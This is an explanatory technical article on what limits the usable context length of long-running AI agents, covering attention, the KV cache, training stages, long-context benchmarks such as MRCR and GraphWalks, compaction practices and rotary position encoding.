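# How far pretraining and architecture fix the context limits of long-running AI agents

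## Why long tasks run into a context limit

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by using tools in a loop. It searches the web, reads files or runs programs, and uses each result to choose the next step. The model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and it tends to use long texts less well than short ones. An agent that works for several hours produces far more text than fits. Developers can build models that accept more text, or have the agent summarise its past work, keep notes or pass parts of the job to helpers. How much these methods can help depends on what causes the limit, and in particular on how much of it is permanently set in the early stages of a model's training.

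### Tokens, attention and the agent loop

Language models process text as tokens, short strings that are often a word or a piece of one. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, estimates that 200,000 tokens is about 500 pages. Given a sequence of tokens, a model computes a probability for every possible next token. The software samples one using these probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again.

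Most current models are transformers, which use attention to relate tokens to one another. For every token, the model computes three lists of numbers called a query, a key and a value. To process a new token, it compares that token's query with the keys of all the earlier tokens, converts the results into weights that sum to one, and adds up the values in proportion to those weights. A name on page 3 can affect a word on page 400 only through this operation. Because the model compares every token with every token before it, the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length, so doubling the text requires about four times as many.

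The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change when new ones arrive, so the serving software keeps them in memory, in the KV cache, instead of recomputing them. In a standard transformer, this cache grows by the same amount with every token. The largest model in the K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026) has 61 layers. For each token, every layer stores eight keys and eight values of 128 numbers each, which comes to about 125,000 numbers across all layers.

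The context window is the largest number of tokens that a model can handle in one request, counting both input and output. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, the standing instructions, tool definitions, messages, tool results and answer all count toward this limit, including any reasoning the model writes before it answers. Cached tokens cost less but take up just as much of the window.

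A model carries nothing over from one request to the next. The history is stored by the harness, the program that runs the model's tool calls and assembles each request. Earendil, the company behind the coding agent Pi, describes the cycle in *How Compaction Works in Pi* (2026). The first request holds the instructions, the tool definitions and the user's message. The model returns a tool call, the harness runs it, and the next request contains the whole conversation so far, with the tool result at the end. The cycle repeats until the history exceeds the context window and the server rejects the request.

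In practice, most of a coding agent's input is earlier history. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) covers 4,265 sessions from 43 developers who used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. The median call to the model carried about 119,000 tokens of earlier history, 875 tokens of new input and 214 tokens of output. About 96 percent of the 54.9 billion input tokens came from the cache, meaning the model had already processed them.

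### How fast a window fills

Suppose an agent starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions, tool definitions and project files, and each step adds 3,500 tokens of tool output and model text. A window of *W* tokens then lasts for (*W* − 20,000) / 3,500 steps, which is about 51 steps for a 200,000-token window and 280 for a million-token window. Because every request repeats the full history, the first 51 requests contain about 5.5 million input tokens in total.

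The context window must also have room for the output. The model page for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which at most 922,000 can be input. The agent in the example would reach that input limit after 257 steps.

For ordinary programming, 3,500 tokens a step is fairly high. Anthropic's *Explore the context window*, a simulated Claude Code session, has file reads of 1,100 to 2,400 tokens and a test run of 1,200. Zhu and colleagues found that context grew by an average of about 1,700 tokens a step in Claude Code and 1,800 in Codex. At those rates, the smaller window lasts roughly 100 steps and the larger one about 550.

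Many tasks end well before that. Half of the sessions in *TraceLab* had 15 or fewer steps that followed a tool result, and only 9.7 percent ever reached compaction, in which the harness replaces earlier history with a shorter version, usually a summary. But the longest one percent ran past 1,100 steps. Benchmarks mostly test shorter tasks. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026), runs on SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs to repair, had a median of about 40 turns for a smaller model and 70 to 74 for a larger one. With 128,000 tokens available, the harness's method of context management, which picks the part of the history that goes into the next request, made almost no difference to the agents' behaviour. Differences appeared only when space was tight, as it was at 32,000 tokens. A method may therefore look useless on such a benchmark only because the runs were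 too short to need it.

### Window, effective length and need

A model's advertised window is the maximum input it accepts, which doesn't measure how well the model uses that input. The effective context length is the input length up to which a model still performs above a stated threshold on a given test, so it is defined only for a particular test and threshold. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) gives a small example in which three models of one family had to follow a variable through six changes of value. Qwen3-8B was already doing worse at 16,000 tokens, while the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models were still correct at 28,000, the longest input in the experiment.

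This fall in accuracy as the input grows, while the task stays the same, is called long-input degradation, or context rot. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) found that accuracy fell even when the model could retrieve everything relevant and the input contained no distractions, so failure to find the relevant passage does not fully explain the effect. The result covers five models and four tasks, which makes it stronger evidence that the effect exists than of how common it is.

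The amount of information needed at any one moment depends on the task and can be tiny compared with the history. *MEMENTO* (Zhang, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B to answer questions about books of up to 2.5 million tokens by searching the text and keeping notes, with never more than 20,000 tokens in context. Accuracy rose from 36.9 to 67.8 percent. A far larger model, GLM-5.3, reached 74.3 percent with the whole book in its window, at 26 times the cost. So most of these questions needed only a small part of the book at a time. Other tasks are harder to divide. To check whether any two clauses of a long contract contradict each other, an agent may need any pair of them in context together, and it cannot know beforehand which pair.

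### The stages of training

Developers train a model in stages. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, the model learns to predict the next token on a broad corpus, mostly in short sequences. Context extension continues the same kind of training on longer sequences, and many developers count it as part of "mid-training". In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, a grader scores each complete attempt (a rollout), and training makes the choices that led to better scores more likely. The largest *K2-Horizon* model went through the following stages.

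| Stage | Sequence or context length | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 8k | 15.1 trillion |
| Context extension, first stage | 32k | 1.09 trillion |
| Context extension, second stage | 128k | 0.50 trillion |
| Context extension, last two stages | 512k | 0.32 trillion |
| RL, search tasks only | 96k | about 0.005 trillion (estimate) |
| Fine-tuning on demonstrations | 512k | 0.33 trillion |

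The RL figure comes from 40 rounds of 2,048 rollouts, averaging about 58,000 tokens each. It covers only the search model, one of five specialists that the K2 Team trained separately and then merged. About 84 percent of each search rollout was tool output, which does not enter the update directly, so the model learned from fewer than a billion tokens of its own text. Pretraining used about 3,000 times as many tokens as the entire search run.

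Other recent models divide their budgets in a similar way. According to the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), 0.9 trillion of about 12 trillion tokens went into the stage that extended the context window to a million tokens. Even these figures overstate the amount of training on long sequences, because developers also include short ones in these stages. In the 256K stage of *ZGCM-1* (2026), an open model for mathematics and search, only 31 billion of 180 billion tokens came from sequences longer than 64K.

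RL on the K2 model also ran at lengths far below the 512k tokens that the model had by then seen in training. The experiment, not the model, set the 96k context limit for search. During training, the share of rollouts cut off by this limit rose from 14.3 to 22.4 percent. The average score among rollouts that finished rose from 55.4 to 61.8 percent, but if the cut-off rollouts count as failures, the average across all rollouts barely changed, from 47.6 to 47.9 percent.

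### Three senses of "fixed"

People may mean different things when they say a model's usable context length is fixed, and the remedies differ in cost by orders of magnitude.

The architecture may set the context limit, because attention has to divide its weights among more tokens as the context grows, and the cache has to fit into memory. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* similarly describes a limited "attention budget" that is spread across a growing number of pairs of tokens. If these constraints fully explain the limit, only a different design will help, but some of what looks like architecture is adjustable. For example, the K2 Team raised a constant in the position encoding, the part of the model that represents the order of tokens, from 500,000 to 10 million as it lengthened the sequences.

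They may mean the pretraining data. Anthropic gives this as a second cause because short sequences are more common in training, which leaves models with less practice at connections that span a whole long input. Fixing this would mean repeating pretraining, the most expensive stage, with different data, and longer sequences alone may not be enough. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) found that longer training windows helped only up to a middle range, beyond which both next-token prediction and closed-book question answering got worse. Longer training windows did work better on longer test texts. The result is therefore stronger evidence about how long windows hurt performance on ordinary short tasks than about how useful they are to an agent with a long history.

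Or they may mean only that context extension has set the length by the time RL starts. That is a much weaker claim, because developers can repeat this stage with relatively little compute. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) tracked scores on RULER, a set of synthetic tests at controlled input lengths, through an extension run of 117 billion tokens. The scores were within about one point of their final value after the first 30 billion. In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), 100 billion tokens of agent-oriented training at 256K brought a model with an 8K window to within about five points of its long-context counterpart at lengths up to 128K, though it trailed by 14 at 256K. Both runs are small compared with pretraining on ten trillion tokens or more. However, RULER is easier than working from a real agent's history, and a model may score well on it long before it can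 reason over hundreds of thousands of tokens of tool output.

### What the two sides predict

One view is that the usable length, in one of these senses, is fixed before RL begins, and that RL can only work within it. The closest thing to a general argument for this view comes from research on reasoning. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes mid-training as the stage that instils behaviours which RL later amplifies. It cites an experiment in which the same RL recipe produced strong gains on Qwen models but failed on Llama models, whose earlier training had contained less reasoning. The same may plausibly hold for context length, but that is an inference.

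The opposing view is that agents can escape the limit if they are trained to manage their context. Li, Hou and colleagues (*CompactionRL*, 2026) trained models to write their own summaries as part of the task, so that a rollout could run to four times the maximum length the model processed at once. They report that the trained models scored higher than the same base models did when summarising without this training.

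The two views partly concern different quantities, the length of a single request and the length of a task, so both could be true of the same model. But they lead to different predictions. If the limit is fixed before RL, RL may raise accuracy at every length, but the length at which accuracy collapses should stay roughly where context extension left it. Two base models with different extension stages should still differ after identical RL, and a trained agent should lose most of its advantage once the untrained model gets the same harness and enough attempts. If training an agent to manage its context gets around the limit, the agent should keep succeeding on tasks many times longer than the window with a constant context budget. It should also beat its own base model in the same harness, and a larger window should add little.

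Some results don't settle whether the limit is fixed. *GoLongRL* (2026) trained models by RL at 160K tokens and found that the gains carried over to longer inputs. This is evidence against a fixed limit only if the base models could not already use inputs of that length.

The third prediction of the first view rests on the idea of elicitation, which means bringing out an ability that a model already has rather than giving it a new one. A common test compares pass@1, the success rate of a single attempt, with pass@32, the share of tasks that at least one of 32 attempts solves. Elicitation mainly raises pass@1. When the K2 Team trained a specialist model for office work, pass@1 rose from 73.3 to 89.3 percent and pass@32 from 90.7 to 98.1 percent. Most of the gain was therefore elicitation, but the share of tasks that no attempt solved also fell, from 9.3 to 1.9 percent.

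## How accuracy changes as the window fills

To measure how much longer input reduces accuracy, a tester has to lengthen the text without making the task harder. This is difficult because a longer document usually contains more passages that resemble the answer, and in some tests the problem itself grows. Scores therefore depend heavily on the test. At a million tokens, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 scores 97.5 percent on one kind of question about a long list of links and 79.4 percent on another.

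### Types of test

The simplest test is the "needle in a haystack". A tester hides one sentence, such as a classmate's tip to write every week, in a long collection of essays, then asks the model what the classmate advised. The sentence and the question share most of their words, so the model can find the sentence just by matching words. Models came to score almost perfectly, and according to Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025), this created the impression that long input was largely a solved problem.

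RULER, which Nvidia released in 2024, was an early attempt at a harder test, with 13 tasks involving retrieval, aggregation and reasoning. In the results collected in *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), only Gemini 1.5 Pro and Jamba-1.5-large scored above 90 percent at 128,000 tokens, and GPT-4 scored 81.2 percent.

MRCR (multi-round co-reference resolution) uses several needles that are nearly the same. The model reads a long conversation in which a user has asked eight times for, say, a poem about tapirs, among many other requests. It must then reproduce the fourth poem. The topic narrows the search to eight passages, and the model can identify the right one only by its order. The score averages how closely the model's output matches the correct text, so it isn't strictly a percentage of right answers. Most laboratories now report the second version, MRCR v2, with eight needles.

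In NoLiMa, the needle and the question share no important words. In one pair, the needle is a sentence saying that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum, and the question is which character has been to Helsinki. To answer, the model must have learned that the museum is in Helsinki. Chroma points out that 72.4 percent of NoLiMa's needle-question pairs need such outside knowledge, so a low score may reflect missing knowledge as well as a failure to find the needle.

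GraphWalks fills the input with a list of one-way links between nodes that have random names. Suppose the links are A→B, A→C, B→D, C→D and D→E. For a "parents" question, the model has to name the nodes that link directly to D, which are B and C. For a breadth-first search question, it has to name the nodes exactly two links away from A. The answer is D, but the model must first find B and C and then look up the links from each. The score, called F1, combines precision *P*, the share of the named nodes that are right, with recall *R*, the share of the right nodes that the model named:

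F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

A model that answers only "B" to the parents question has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/2, which gives an F1 of 2/3.

In aggregation tasks, the answer depends on nearly the whole input. For example, a model might have to read 5,000 customer messages and work out in which month complaints outnumbered compliments. Overlooking a few hundred messages could change the answer. The OOLONG benchmark (2025) is built from questions of this kind.

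These tests differ in what grows with the input. In MRCR, the number of needles stays at eight while the conversation around them gets longer. In GraphWalks, the graph gets larger, so, as Chroma notes, a fall in the score reflects both the longer input and the harder problem. The same is true of most aggregation tasks. Latent List is an exception, because the model has to track a fixed number of changes to a list in a computer program, however much filler surrounds them. Filler made of extra changes that cancelled each other out lowered models' scores more than filler that only printed text.

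### Chroma's controlled experiments

In July 2025, researchers at Chroma tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3, at eight input lengths and with the needle in eleven positions, making 194,480 model calls in total. Chroma makes a search database for AI applications, so it has a commercial interest in showing that models use long inputs badly, but the study's design is careful and Chroma published the code.

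The first experiment varied how closely the needle resembled the question. Chroma's researchers wrote eight needles for each question and measured the resemblance with embedding models, which turn texts with related meanings into similar lists of numbers. On short inputs, the stronger models did well even with the needles that least resembled the question. As the input grew, accuracy fell faster for these needles than for the close matches. For each pair of needle and question, only the amount of irrelevant text changed, so the pair's difficulty can't explain the fall. The needle's position made no notable difference.

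The researchers then added distractors, sentences on the same topic that don't answer the question. For a question about the best advice from a college classmate, one distractor gave the best advice from a college professor and another gave the worst advice from the classmate. A single distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the loss grew as the input got longer. When they failed, Claude models tended to reply that they could find no answer, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong one. An agent's history is full of such distractors, such as an earlier version of a file or the output of a test that has since changed.

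The third result is that all 18 models did better on average when the researchers shuffled the sentences of the surrounding essays into random order. This is harder to interpret, because a stray sentence might be expected to stand out more in a coherent essay, and Chroma offers no explanation. Chroma also found no consistent effect of topic. Among essays, models found needles about information retrieval more easily than needles about writing, but among scientific papers they found both about equally well.

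Two further experiments came closer to ordinary use. In the first, models answered 306 questions about earlier chats between a user and an assistant, given either the full history, which averaged about 113,000 tokens, or only the relevant parts, which averaged about 300. Every model did clearly better with the short version. Reasoning before answering raised scores on both versions but didn't close the gap. In the second, models had to copy out a text that repeated one word throughout, except for a single different word. The texts ranged from 25 to 10,000 words, and every model did worse as the text got longer. Models often kept repeating the word until they reached their output limit, and at around 5,000 words Qwen3-8B began to write about needing a break and perhaps going to the beach. Because the output grows with the input, this test also measures how reliably a model can sustain a long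 answer.

In most of these experiments the model had to find the relevant passage, but *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* suggests that finding it more reliably would not fully solve the problem. But both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer models' scores have changed a great deal.

### Eight needles near a million tokens

The table gives eight-needle MRCR v2 scores in rough order of release. The scores for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 come from Anthropic's system card (technical report) for Opus 4.6. OpenAI published the scores for GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 when it released GPT-5.5, and the rest come from its announcement of GPT-6 Astra.

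| Model | 128K–256K | 256K–512K | 512K–1M | Reasoning setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.8 | – | 18.5 | 64k tokens |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.9 | – | 78.3 | 64k tokens |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.3 | 57.5 | 36.6 | extra high |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.2 | – | 32.2 | unspecified |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5 | 81.5 | 74.0 | extra high |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 91.5 | 73.8 | best of all settings |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 100.0 | 96.3 | best of all settings |

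Anthropic's "1M" group runs from 524,000 to 1,024,000 tokens, which is almost the same as OpenAI's 512K to 1M when those are counted in powers of two. But the companies' models divide text into tokens differently, and some of the problems exceeded a million tokens for Claude. Anthropic ran these on an internal system that accepts longer inputs. Leaving these problems out changed the Opus 4.6 score by less than one point.

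The settings make a larger difference. *Long Context Benchmarks* lists three scores for GPT-5.2 at about 256,000 tokens. An outside evaluator measured 63.9, while OpenAI reported 70.0 for the whole set and 77.0 for 128K to 256K. A ten-point gap between two companies' models may therefore mean little. Changes within one company's series are more informative, and some are much larger than ten points.

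In September 2025, Sonnet 4.5 could barely do the task. It scored even lower at 256K than at a million, which suggests that something other than length caused it to fail at both. Five months later, Opus 4.6 scored 78.3. In OpenAI's series, the score in the longest range rose from 36.6 with GPT-5.4 to 74.0 with GPT-5.5, and from 73.8 with GPT-5.6 Sol to 96.3 with GPT-6 Astra. The best model's accuracy on this task now hardly declines on long inputs.

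The improvement was uneven. From Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7, the score fell from 91.9 to 59.2 in the shorter range and from 78.3 to 32.2 in the longest. GPT-5.6 Sol was no better than GPT-5.5 above 512K, although it gained ten points in the range below. GPT-5.5 far outscored GPT-5.4 on the longest inputs but did slightly worse between 64K and 128K (83.1 against 86.0).

That small reversal shows how much a model's effective context length depends on the chosen threshold, which a single figure hides. With a minimum score of 80, the effective length on this test is 128K for GPT-5.4 and 512K for GPT-5.5. With a minimum of 85, GPT-5.4 stays at 128K, but GPT-5.5 drops to 64K because it scores below 85 from 64K to 128K before recovering at 128K to 256K.

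A model can also look better at long context because its window is too short for the longest tests. *Long Context Benchmarks* compares GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.2, whose window ended at 256K. Up to that length, their scores were never more than 2.3 points apart. GPT-5.4 looked worse only because it accepted longer inputs, on which its score dropped steeply.

### Following links through a graph

Results on GraphWalks are less favourable. The Claude scores below are from Anthropic's card for Opus 4.6 and its later card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The GPT scores are from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 release.

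| Model | Search, 256K | Search, 1M | Parents, 256K | Parents, 1M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44.9 | 25.6 | 81.0 | 50.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.5 | 41.2 | 95.1 | 71.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.5 | 9.4 | 82.8 | 44.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 73.7 | 45.4 | 90.1 | 58.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.9 | 68.1 | 99.3 | 83.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 85.7 | 74.3 | 99.9 | 95.5 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 91.1 | 79.4 | 99.96 | 97.5 |

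A parents question takes one pass through the list to find every link that ends at the given node. Mythos 5 does this almost without error at 256K and loses only 2.5 points at a million tokens. In a breadth-first search, each lookup depends on the result of the one before, and the same model drops by 11.7 points over the same range, probably partly because early mistakes carry over to later steps. But Mythos 5 already scores nine points below perfect on the search at 256K, where its single lookups are nearly perfect, so it probably also has trouble keeping track of the nodes it has reached.

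It is unclear how much of the fall between 256K and a million comes from length alone, since the longer input also holds a graph about four times as large. The distinction may not matter to someone who wants to know whether an agent can trace a chain of function calls through a large codebase, because a longer input there also usually means more links to follow. But it does matter for working out what sets the limit, because even a person would make more mistakes on the larger graph.

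Comparisons between companies are again weak. Anthropic found that the correct answer to many GraphWalks problems was an empty set, and that the published formula gave that answer zero points. It changed the formula for its own models and reworded the search question, which had been ambiguous about whether to include nodes at smaller distances. The GPT-5.5 scores in Anthropic's table come from OpenAI, so part of the gap may be due to scoring. This doesn't affect comparisons among Claude models, where the score on the search task at a million tokens nearly doubled from Opus 4.6 to Mythos 5.

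Opus 4.7 is again an exception. According to OpenAI, it scored 76.9 on breadth-first search at 256K, up from 61.5 for Opus 4.6, but its MRCR score at a similar length fell by more than 30 points. Long-context ability is evidently not a single quantity, since the new version got better at one use of long input and worse at another.

### When the agent fills its own context

In all these tests, the model reads someone else's text once. An agent's context consists largely of its own tool calls, their results, and traces of failed attempts. It also builds up gradually, and a mistake made at step 50 is still there at step 500.

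ProgramBench is the nearest thing to a standard test of how accuracy changes as the window fills. The agent receives a working program and its documentation, but not the source code, and has to write new code that behaves the same way. Hidden tests compare the behaviour of the two programs. The programs to be reproduced range from small command-line utilities to large systems such as the SQLite database. Anthropic used ProgramBench as the only long-context evaluation in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, reasoning that the runs vary in length up to the full million tokens and resemble practical work.

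The agents worked in five episodes. Each episode continued from the previous one's code but started with a fresh context budget of up to a million tokens. Opus 5 passed 83 percent of the hidden tests after the first episode and 93 percent after the fifth. Opus 4.8 went from 80 to 90 percent, and Mythos 5 from 84 to 93.

These are strong results on long tasks, but they give little evidence about how much accuracy degrades as the context fills. Each score combines what an agent did early in an episode, with a nearly empty context, and what it did near the end. The improvement from one episode to the next shows that more work helps when the context starts afresh and files carry the progress forward. It doesn't show whether the same agent would have done better or worse with five million tokens of continuous history.

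Results on web research are similar. On DeepSearchQA, a set of 900 questions that call for exhaustive lists of answers, Anthropic gave its models a budget of a million tokens and no compaction. Mythos 5 had an F1 score of 94.2 and Opus 4.8 had 93.1, though the two are 11 points apart on GraphWalks breadth-first search at a million tokens. Perhaps most runs used far less than the full budget, or perhaps collecting a list from web pages rarely requires the model to connect distant parts of its history. Either way, a weakness on GraphWalks need not limit an agent's everyday work.

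Longer tasks give an agent more chances to fail. FrontierSWE v2 consists of 34 engineering and research projects, such as translating a physics program from one programming language to another, and the strongest models often work on them for close to 20 hours. Anthropic reports in the model card for Claude Fable 5.1 that it scored highest of the models tested, with 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1. The lost points could be due to context, but they could equally be due to planning, technical skill or the time limit. To isolate the effect of context, a tester would have to give an agent the same next step many times, each time with a different amount of its own earlier work in its context. Chroma's comparison of full and shortened chat histories did roughly this for conversations.

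### Where developers draw the line

Developers have to decide when to compact without such measurements, and many choose a point well below the window. In December 2026, Claude Code began to offer automatic compaction at 400,000 tokens on models that accept a million. Spletzer (2026), in *Autocompact at 400k Feels About Right*, treats 400,000 tokens as the working limit and the rest as spare room for an occasional giant log file. He tries to stay below 200,000, and takes the new option as a sign that Anthropic sees models become less effective beyond a certain length. This is one programmer's experience and his guess about Anthropic's reasons, though other users had also noticed the option and asked why they should keep the larger window.

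OpenAI set similar limits in its own products. It gave GPT-5.5 a window of 400,000 tokens in its coding agent Codex and a million for developers who call the model directly. *Long Context Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.4's standard mode ended at 272,000 tokens and that use of the longer window counted double for billing. Limits like these can't be read as measurements of accuracy, because the cost of resending a long history would be enough to justify them.

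Anthropic's benchmark runs are somewhat better evidence, since a company has good reason to choose the settings that score highest. On BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web, Anthropic had Opus 4.6 compact its context at 50,000 tokens, one twentieth of its window. It raised the trigger to 200,000 tokens for Mythos 5 and kept it there for Opus 5. On DRACO, a test of long research reports, it ran Mythos 5 with a budget of 980,000 tokens and no compaction, because compaction didn't significantly help. These choices suggest that newer models lose less by keeping a long history, at least in research tasks.

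### What the jumps reveal about training

As of late 2026, the best models can pick out one of several similar passages, or list the direct links to a node, with little loss of accuracy up to a million tokens. Accuracy still drops clearly on tasks in which each lookup depends on the one before. There is too little evidence to say how far the same progress extends to aggregation over a whole input or to long histories of an agent's own work.

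Within a year, the best MRCR score near a million tokens in the table rose from 18.5 to 96.3, so the poor scores of 2025 didn't reflect a permanent limit on language models. They may still have reflected a limit of those particular models. A new release can differ from the last in its architecture, pretraining data, context extension and reinforcement learning all at once, and any of these could have produced the gain. OpenAI credits GPT-6 Astra as a whole to advances in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, but doesn't say how much each contributed to its performance on long input.

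The amount of reasoning also complicates the comparison. One model may write out the eight candidate poems in order before choosing one, while another answers at once. RL can teach a model to write them out without changing how well it reads distant text. MRCR problems are also easy to generate in large numbers, so a developer could train on them directly and might raise the score without improving much else.

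Drops in accuracy are no easier to trace to a training stage than gains are. If Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 share a pretrained base, the drop on MRCR happened in later training, which would mean that a model can lose an ability that pretraining and context extension made possible. If they don't, the cause could be at any point in the model's development. To trace a change to one stage, researchers need scores from the same model immediately before and after that stage. Developers of open models sometimes publish these, as JetBrains did when it tracked Mellum2's RULER scores through context extension.

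## Position encoding and the lengths seen in training

Attention alone ignores distance because the score for a query and a key depends only on their vectors. A matching key would score the same from ten tokens back as from ten thousand. Models therefore need a position encoding, and this is the most direct way pretraining could limit how much text an agent can use. A model that has only related tokens up to 8,000 apart may fail at a distance of 80,000, however much memory the server has.

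### How rotary encoding represents distance

Most current models use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which groups the numbers in each query and key into pairs. Each pair gives the coordinates of an arrow in a plane. Before the model compares a query with a key, it turns every arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. For pair number i, the turn per token, in radians, is

θᵢ = base^(−2i/d)

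Here d is the number of entries in the key, i runs from 0 to d/2 − 1, and the base is a constant that the developers choose. At position p, the pair (x, y) becomes

(x cos pθᵢ − y sin pθᵢ, x sin pθᵢ + y cos pθᵢ)

Suppose the query is at position 500 and the key at position 480. Their arrows have turned by 500θᵢ and 480θᵢ, but the score depends only on the angle between them, so only the difference, 20θᵢ, matters. If both arrows have length 1 and started in the same direction, the pair adds cos(mθᵢ) to the score at distance m. The full score is the sum over all pairs.

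The pairs turn at different speeds. With a base of 10,000 and keys of 128 numbers, the first pair turns by one radian per token and completes a circle every 6.3 tokens. The last pair, i = 63, turns by 10,000^(−126/128), or about 0.0001155 radians per token. Its wavelength, the distance over which it completes one circle, is 2π / 0.0001155, or about 54,400 tokens. A training window of 4,096 tokens covers 7.5 percent of that circle, or 27 degrees. Of the 64 pairs, 18 never complete a circle within the window.

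### Why unseen angles cause errors

Within those 27 degrees, the slowest pair's cosine falls only from 1 to 0.89, so training can produce queries and keys that rely on this pair being nearly constant. If the same model then reads 32,768 tokens, the pair turns by up to 217 degrees, where the cosine is −0.80. A contribution that always raised a matching key's score now lowers it. The other slow pairs also turn beyond the angles seen in training, and the model has not learned to correct for this.

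The usual way to extend a RoPE model beyond its training length is to slow the rotations that encode position. *Base of RoPE Bounds Context Length* (Men, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes the main methods in terms of a factor s, the new length divided by the old one. Position interpolation divides every position by s. When the context grows from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, s is 8, and a distance of 32,000 produces the same angles that 4,000 did before. But neighbouring tokens then differ by only an eighth of a radian in the fastest-rotating pair of dimensions, instead of a whole radian, which makes the order of nearby words harder to distinguish.

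A second method multiplies the base by s^(d/(d−2)). This leaves the fastest pair unchanged and slows the slowest by a factor of exactly s. In the example, the base goes from 10,000 to about 83,000. YaRN, which many open models use, stretches the slow pairs to cover the new length and leaves the fast ones unchanged, as *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) explains. The fast pairs don't need stretching because they have already been through every angle many times in training.

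### How the base limits usable length

Men and colleagues argue that avoiding unseen angles isn't enough. They ask how much higher a key similar to the query scores, on average, than a random key at the same distance. If the entries of queries and keys are independent and vary equally, this advantage is proportional to

B(m) = cos(mθ₀) + cos(mθ₁) + … + cos(mθ₆₃)

At distance 0, every cosine is 1 and their sum, B(m), is 64. At longer distances, the fast pairs' cosines scatter between 1 and −1 and largely cancel, so the sum depends on the pairs that have barely turned. When too few of these remain, B(m) drops below zero and a random key outscores a matching one. The usable length is the longest one within which B(m) never drops below zero. A larger base makes more pairs turn slowly, and the paper gives the smallest sufficient base for each length.

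| Context length | Smallest sufficient base |
|---|---|
| 4K | 27,000 |
| 32K | 640,000 |
| 128K | 7.8 million |
| 512K | 64 million |
| 1M | 510 million |

For a 32K context, the lower bound on the base is nearly eight times the 83,000 that is enough to avoid unseen angles. To separate the two explanations, Men and colleagues extended Llama 2 to 32K in two ways that both kept all angles within the trained range. One raised the base to 5 million. The other slowed the slow pairs by a factor of eight, which left B(m) negative at many distances. On a retrieval test at 30,000 tokens, the first model scored 27 percent and the second scored zero.

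They also trained a 2-billion-parameter model from scratch with a base of only 100. After a trillion tokens in sequences of 4,096, it could retrieve information from only about the last 500 tokens. Further training at 32K with a base of 10,000 lengthened this range, and a base of one million lengthened it more. So the limit had been present throughout pretraining, but changing one constant and training further loosened it.

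The bound is only approximate. Llama 2 retrieves well across its whole window of 4,096 tokens, although the bound implies that its base of 10,000 is too small for that length. Men and colleagues suggest that successive layers can relay information over distances that no single layer could cover. On small artificial tasks, *Disentangling the Expressivity of RoPE* (2026) found that the best base depends on the task.

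RoPE may also have an upper limit on context length. With a very large base, the slowest pairs turn so little per token that the computer's number format rounds the difference away. Liu (2026) calculates in *Rotary Positional Embeddings as Phase Modulation* that this becomes a hard barrier beyond about a million tokens, regardless of training. If so, the barrier applies to RoPE at a given numerical precision, and developers could avoid it by using a more precise format for the angles or another encoding. The Olmo Hybrid team removed RoPE during context extension, and the model scored 85.0 on RULER at 64K, compared with 76.9 with YaRN. Its recurrent layers also carry information about order, so the result may not hold for a standard transformer.

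### Long distances are rare in training

Even within the training window, a model sees far more pairs of tokens at short distances than at long ones. A sequence of L tokens contains L − i pairs at distance i. In 4,096 tokens, distance 1 occurs 4,095 times and distance 4,000 only 96 times. *Why Does the Effective Context Length of LLMs Fall Short?* (An, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposes that this imbalance explains why most open models of the time had effective context lengths less than half their training lengths.

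Short documents add to the imbalance. If every training sequence filled a 2,048-token window, 25 percent of token pairs would be at least 1,024 tokens apart. In SlimPajama, a public pretraining corpus, the figure is below 20 percent.

To test the idea, the researchers trained two 1.3-billion-parameter models from scratch on a trillion tokens each, one with sequences of 2,048 tokens and the other with 4,096. After every 10 billion tokens, they hid four six-digit numbers in texts of increasing length and recorded how long the text could get before the model failed to find at least two. The 4K model reached an effective length of about 1,400 tokens after 400 billion training tokens. The 2K model needed about a trillion to reach the same length.

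The difference between the two models nearly disappeared when An and colleagues counted how often each had encountered a given distance between tokens. Both reached an effective length of 1,280 tokens after about 100 billion token pairs at that distance. Longer training sequences seem to help mainly because they contain more examples of long distances. This result comes from two small models trained on one corpus, so it can't establish a general law, but it explains why the last part of a training window is often the least reliable. In their tests of 13 open models, most failures occurred when the needle was in the first third of the document, farthest from the question.

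### STRING

If the rarest distances are the problem, a model might do better without them. STRING (shifted rotary position embedding), also from An and colleagues, avoids them while the model is running, without changing any weights. It leaves distances below a shift S as they are. It subtracts S from every longer distance and adds back a small constant W, so the nearest tokens still have the smallest distances. The researchers set S to a third of the training window and W to 128.

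In a window of 120,000 tokens, S is 40,000. A token 30,000 back keeps its true distance, while one 110,000 back gets the angles for 70,128, a distance that occurs much more often in training. But some tokens at different distances now get the same angles. A token 69,872 back, for example, gets the same angles as the one 30,000 back. The model has to tell such tokens apart by their content, so STRING should suit retrieval better than tasks that depend on exact order.

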